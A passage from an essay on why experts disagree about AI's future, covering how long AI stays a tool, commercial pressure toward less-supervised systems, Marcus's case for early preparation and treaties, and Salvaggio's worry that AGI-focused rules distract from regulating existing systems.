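Some disagreement would remain even if everyone wrote this way. People could accept every row of the table and still disagree about whether models will learn to build up experience in a job, or whether AI will speed up research tenfold or twofold. Toner also thinks it is unclear how long AI will remain a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor believe people can and should stay in control of it, but companies have strong commercial reasons to build systems that work for long periods without much supervision. These disputes are about the future, so more tests of today's models will narrow them only slowly.

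Sceptics also disagree about what laws are needed now. In his reply to Newton, Marcus wrote that he would bet heavily on language models running into diminishing returns but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He thought even a 5% chance that he was wrong was enough reason to start preparing at once, partly because a global treaty can take ten years to negotiate. Salvaggio is at least as doubtful about AGI, but he fears that rules written for imagined systems will distract governments from what companies are doing with existing ones.
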